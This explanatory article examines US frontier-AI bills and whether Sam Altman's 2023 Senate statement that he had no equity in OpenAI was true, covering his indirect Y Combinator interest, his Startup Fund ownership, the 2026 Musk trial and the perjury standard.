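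The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill from Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said it would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. Of Altman's three requests, the bill comes closest to meeting the one for independent audits. Its transparency reports resemble the disclosures Montgomery wanted from developers.

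The SAFE AI Act goes further than any of the witnesses proposed. Government staff would test models before a company used them, even internally, whereas Marcus had proposed a review before wide release. A review at that stage would come too late if a model got out of control inside the laboratory. The Commerce Department's AI centre could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which might amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would allow some of the lawsuits Hawley argued for.

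Marcus's influence is harder to find. The bills provide for evaluation before release and for power to stop a model, but they select models by how advanced they are, not by whether they reach 100 million people. Montgomery's precision regulation has fared worse, since all three bills regulate powerful models rather than particular uses of AI. A bank's use of a chatbot to sort loan applications would be left to other laws, including state laws.

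The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The executive branch has been quicker. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Altman had asked Kennedy for independent audits at the May 2023 hearing, although he wanted them as part of a law.

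## Altman's statement that he had no equity in OpenAI

After Altman sidestepped the question about administering the rules himself, Kennedy asked, "You make a lot of money, do you?" According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman answered, "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." When Kennedy asked "Really?", Altman said yes. Kennedy called that interesting and told him he needed "a lawyer or an agent". Altman said he was doing the job because he loved it, and Kennedy ended his questioning.

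Kennedy had asked about income, and Altman brought up equity himself. Founders of successful technology companies usually get rich from their shares, not their salaries, so a low salary alone would have proved little. By adding that he had no equity, Altman implied that he would not profit from the company whose regulation he was discussing. Kennedy seems to have taken it that way, since his joke about an agent only works if Altman had negotiated a bad deal for himself.

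### Direct equity and an indirect interest

Someone with direct equity in a company owns its shares in their own name. A person can also have an indirect interest by owning part of another entity that holds the shares, often a venture fund. Such a fund pools investors' money to buy shares in startups, and its partners divide the proceeds when it sells them.

For example, if a fund owns 1% of a company worth $100 billion, its shares are worth $1 billion. A partner who holds 1% of the fund has a portion worth $10 million, before the managers' fees. The partner owns no shares in the company and normally can't vote the fund's shares or decide when to sell them. But if the company doubles in value, the partner's portion doubles to $20 million.

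Altman had an interest of this second kind through a share in an investment in OpenAI by Y Combinator, which he used to run. The figures in the example are not his, but they show why a tiny percentage of a very valuable company can be worth a lot. KTVU's *Live updates* on the 2026 trial put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. At that valuation, the imaginary partner's share would be worth about $85 million.

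### When the Y Combinator interest became public

*Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026), a report on Altman's court appearance that May, describes him as admitting "for the first time ever" that he had equity in OpenAI, through Y Combinator, but he had already admitted this almost three years earlier.

On 22 June 2023, five weeks after the Senate hearing, Altman discussed whether he had a financial interest in OpenAI at a Bloomberg technology conference. According to Fortune (2023), he said he held no stake in the company and stood to gain only an "immaterial" fraction of his initial investment through Y Combinator. He joked that he had wondered about taking a single share so he would never have to answer the question again.

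Fortune also wrote that Altman had given the New York Times the same answer in March, two months before the hearing. It isn't clear from Fortune's wording whether he mentioned the Y Combinator interest then or only said that he had no stake. If he did, the interest was public before he testified, and it would be hard to accuse him of hiding it from the public. But he would also have thought about the exception recently and still left it out when he spoke to Kennedy.

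Altman's written answers to Kennedy's follow-up questions are dated 22 June, the same day as the Bloomberg event. Kennedy's questions about safety tests did not require Altman to discuss his finances, but he could have added a sentence to complete his earlier answer.

All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia* describes the Y Combinator investment as publicly known and acknowledged by OpenAI. Rude Vulture reported that deposition testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also confirmed that Altman held an indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund.

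The current version of OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the company's ownership after its reorganisation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors the remaining 47%. A Y Combinator fund would fall within that last group, but the page does not break the group down or mention Altman's interest.

### The Startup Fund and Sequoia

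Two other arrangements complicated Altman's claim to have no financial stake, though they did so in different ways.

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, but Altman legally owned the fund. OpenAI said in February 2024 that putting it in his name was the easiest way to start quickly given the company's structure, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. It also said he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it.

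Owning this fund does not make Altman's answer to Kennedy false, because the fund bought shares in other companies and gave him no equity in OpenAI. OpenAI's explanation is also plausible, since a person can be the nominal owner of something if everyone agrees that the profits belong to someone else. But an owner would ordinarily be entitled to those profits, and a temporary arrangement that lasted about three years should have been clearly disclosed.

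OpenAI's own directors apparently had not understood the arrangement. According to the testimony reported by Rude Vulture, entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering asked board member Adam D'Angelo about possible conflicts of interest. He contacted the other directors, and they learned "that Sam was the owner of the fund" only in the exchange that followed. The arrangement had surprised even the board, so Kennedy could hardly have known to ask about it.

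The second arrangement did involve a stake in OpenAI and, unlike the Y Combinator interest, had not been public. All Global News reports that when the journalist Bari Weiss asked Altman what he might own if OpenAI became a for-profit company, he said he had once held some OpenAI equity through a fund run by Sequoia, a venture capital firm, and had since sold it.

If Altman had not yet sold his Sequoia investment in May 2023, he had two indirect interests in OpenAI when he answered Kennedy, and his statement the following month that Y Combinator was his only source of gain was also incomplete. If he had already sold it, the investment has no bearing on either statement.

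### The cross-examination of 12 May 2026

Musk cofounded OpenAI and gave it roughly $38 million in donations and rent payments. He left its board in 2018 but kept paying rent for its offices until 2020. In his lawsuit, he accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion and the removal of both men from their posts.

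Altman's finances therefore mattered to the case for two reasons. The accusation that he converted OpenAI to enrich himself would be less plausible if he owned none of it. And if he had misled senators about what he owned, jurors might doubt the rest of his evidence.

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo then listed the former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied to or misled people, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its former technology chief. Altman said he disagreed with them.

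The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo challenged Altman for telling senators at the hearing that he had no equity without disclosing an indirect interest through another company. Altman confirmed that he had an interest through Y Combinator. Bloomberg noted that he had repeatedly denied having a *direct* stake. That is accurate for many of his later statements, but he did not use the word "direct" with Kennedy.

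Altman also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started and later gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. These gifts support his claim that he was not motivated by money, at least at the beginning, but they don't explain why he left the Y Combinator interest out of his 2023 answer.

The news was that Altman had confirmed his Y Combinator interest under oath, and that a lawyer had compared it with his Senate testimony in front of a jury, though some coverage treated the interest itself as a revelation. Tech Brew wrote that Altman had told the Senate he had no equity stake "when, it now appears, he did". Altman's lawyers objected to the cross-examination more generally, and filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". That phrase may suit some of what Molo raised, but not the Y Combinator interest, which Altman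 had just confirmed.

Molo centred his closing argument on Altman's credibility. "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win," he told jurors, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's side argued that Musk had placed no restrictions on his donations and had taken part in talks about a for-profit subsidiary.

The advisory jury sided with Altman, and the judge adopted its verdict, but the jurors decided only that Musk had waited too long to sue. The lawyer James Rubinowitz, quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*, wrote that "the whole thing ended on a calendar." The jurors didn't have to decide whether they believed Altman, so the verdict neither supports nor undermines his Senate testimony. The journalist Gerrit De Vynck told PBS that OpenAI had won but that the trial had been "pretty damaging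 and sort of embarrassing" for the company.

### Whether the statement was true

Altman's statement that he had no equity in OpenAI was literally true in the sense in which investors and lawyers normally use the word "equity". They distinguish a share in a fund from equity in the companies it invests in because, as in the example above, the fund owns the shares and the partner has a claim on the fund. His statement was false only if a share in a fund counts as equity in each of those companies. People sometimes use the word that way, as Tech Brew did.

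The statement was still misleading. Kennedy had asked whether Altman made a lot of money, not just whether he held shares, and Altman offered his lack of equity as evidence that he did not. But he would gain if OpenAI became more valuable, which was what mattered in answering that question. He said only "Yes" to Kennedy's surprised "Really?", when he could easily have mentioned Y Combinator.

Altman may have thought the omitted interest was too small to influence him. He called it immaterial in June 2023, and someone as rich as he was might sincerely have seen it that way. Witnesses under time pressure also simplify, and this was a light exchange at the end of Kennedy's turn. These points make deliberate deception less likely, but his answer was still incomplete, and he could have quickly added that he had a small interest through Y Combinator.

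Altman's "No" when Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money is open to a similar complaint. Altman had just said that he loved his current job, so it is fair to read the question as being about his pay at OpenAI. But Kennedy didn't limit it to OpenAI, and someone who knew only this exchange might have thought that Altman wasn't wealthy. His investments in other companies were worth far more than his OpenAI salary, which covered health insurance.

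Marcus, who testified alongside Altman, has since become one of his harshest critics. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* (2026), Marcus wrote that a central theme of his newsletter had been that people should not trust Altman, and cited his own 2024 Guardian article. Altman's answer about equity is weaker evidence for such a sweeping judgment than the testimony of his former colleagues, because he disclosed the fact he had left out at a Bloomberg conference a few weeks later, which suggests he was not trying to keep it secret.

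### The perjury standard

A misleading answer under oath is not necessarily perjury. Under the federal statute, a prosecutor must prove that a witness wilfully stated something material that he did not believe to be true. The leading case on true but misleading answers is *Bronston v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1973.

Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. At a hearing, a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva, and his answer implied that he had not. A jury convicted him of perjury.

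The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the perjury statute does not cover a literally true answer, even if the witness meant it to mislead. The Court put the burden on the questioner to follow up an evasive answer with another question.

Altman's answer looks at least as safe from prosecution as Bronston's. If "equity in OpenAI" means shares in the company, he told the truth. If the phrase is ambiguous, a prosecutor would have to prove that he understood it in the wider sense and knew his answer was false in that sense. He has publicly distinguished between having no stake and having a small interest through Y Combinator, which suggests he used the narrower sense. A prosecutor would also need to show that his pay was material to a hearing about rules for AI. One could argue that it was, because it affected how much weight the senators gave his advice.

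*Bronston* also shows that Kennedy could have asked a more precise question, such as "Do you have any financial interest in OpenAI, direct or indirect?" Altman would then have had to mention Y Combinator or give a plainly false answer. But Kennedy was not trying to establish what Altman owned. He asked about it in passing, made a joke and gave up the floor.

### Altman's other investments and the inquiries of 2026

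In 2026 politicians took more interest in what Altman owned outside OpenAI. In a letter dated 8 May, four days before his cross-examination, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into his financial dealings. The letter concerns conflicts of interest and does not mention his Senate testimony.

One of Altman's holdings discussed in court was Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. According to GeekWire, Altman confirmed that he owned about a third of the company, and financial disclosures in the case valued his stake at roughly $1.65 billion as of late 2025.

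Helion is relevant because it has done business with OpenAI. Altman said that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, but that a 2024 agreement gave it the opportunity to do so in future. He knew of a second agreement, from March 2026, but not its details. He left Helion's board that month.

He testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Molo asked what that meant in practice, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Those are the most important decisions, but much happens between them, and OpenAI employees negotiating with Helion presumably knew that their boss owned a third of it.

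Republican attorneys general have argued that Altman's lack of direct equity is itself a problem, because it leaves his interests less closely aligned with OpenAI's and gives him too little to lose if the company makes a bad deal. At the 2023 Senate hearing, his lack of equity had sounded reassuring because he seemed to have nothing to gain from OpenAI's success.

To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, and Altman's indirect interest in OpenAI were the 0.01% held by the partner in the earlier example. His share of OpenAI's loss would be $10,000, while his third of Helion's gain would be about $33 million. A large direct stake in OpenAI would narrow that gap, but he would need to own a third of the company to close it. Proper recusal and independent approval of such deals would therefore do more good than giving him shares. Shares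 would also strengthen his incentive to put OpenAI's profits ahead of safety, which had worried the senators.

In a Vanity Fair interview recorded in September 2026, Altman said that he had no direct equity in OpenAI and only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through the old Y Combinator investment (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He called turning down equity a mistake and said that not having any had been a "big trust-destroying thing" because most people do not think about money that way. That may be part of the reason, but he had also spent three years explaining the Y Combinator investment, which he could have mentioned in his first answer to Kennedy.

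A share prospectus could eventually give a more exact account of Altman's interests. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially filed a draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, but had not decided when to sell shares. A confidential filing lets the regulator review the draft before investors and the public can read it. Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026.

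Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has invested. A public prospectus would have to describe significant transactions with those companies, which could well include the Helion agreements. It might be less informative about Y Combinator, because its ownership table would generally count the shares that an executive can vote or sell, and a passive investor in a fund can usually do neither with the fund's shares. The table could therefore show Altman with no shares in OpenAI, which would match what he told Kennedy.
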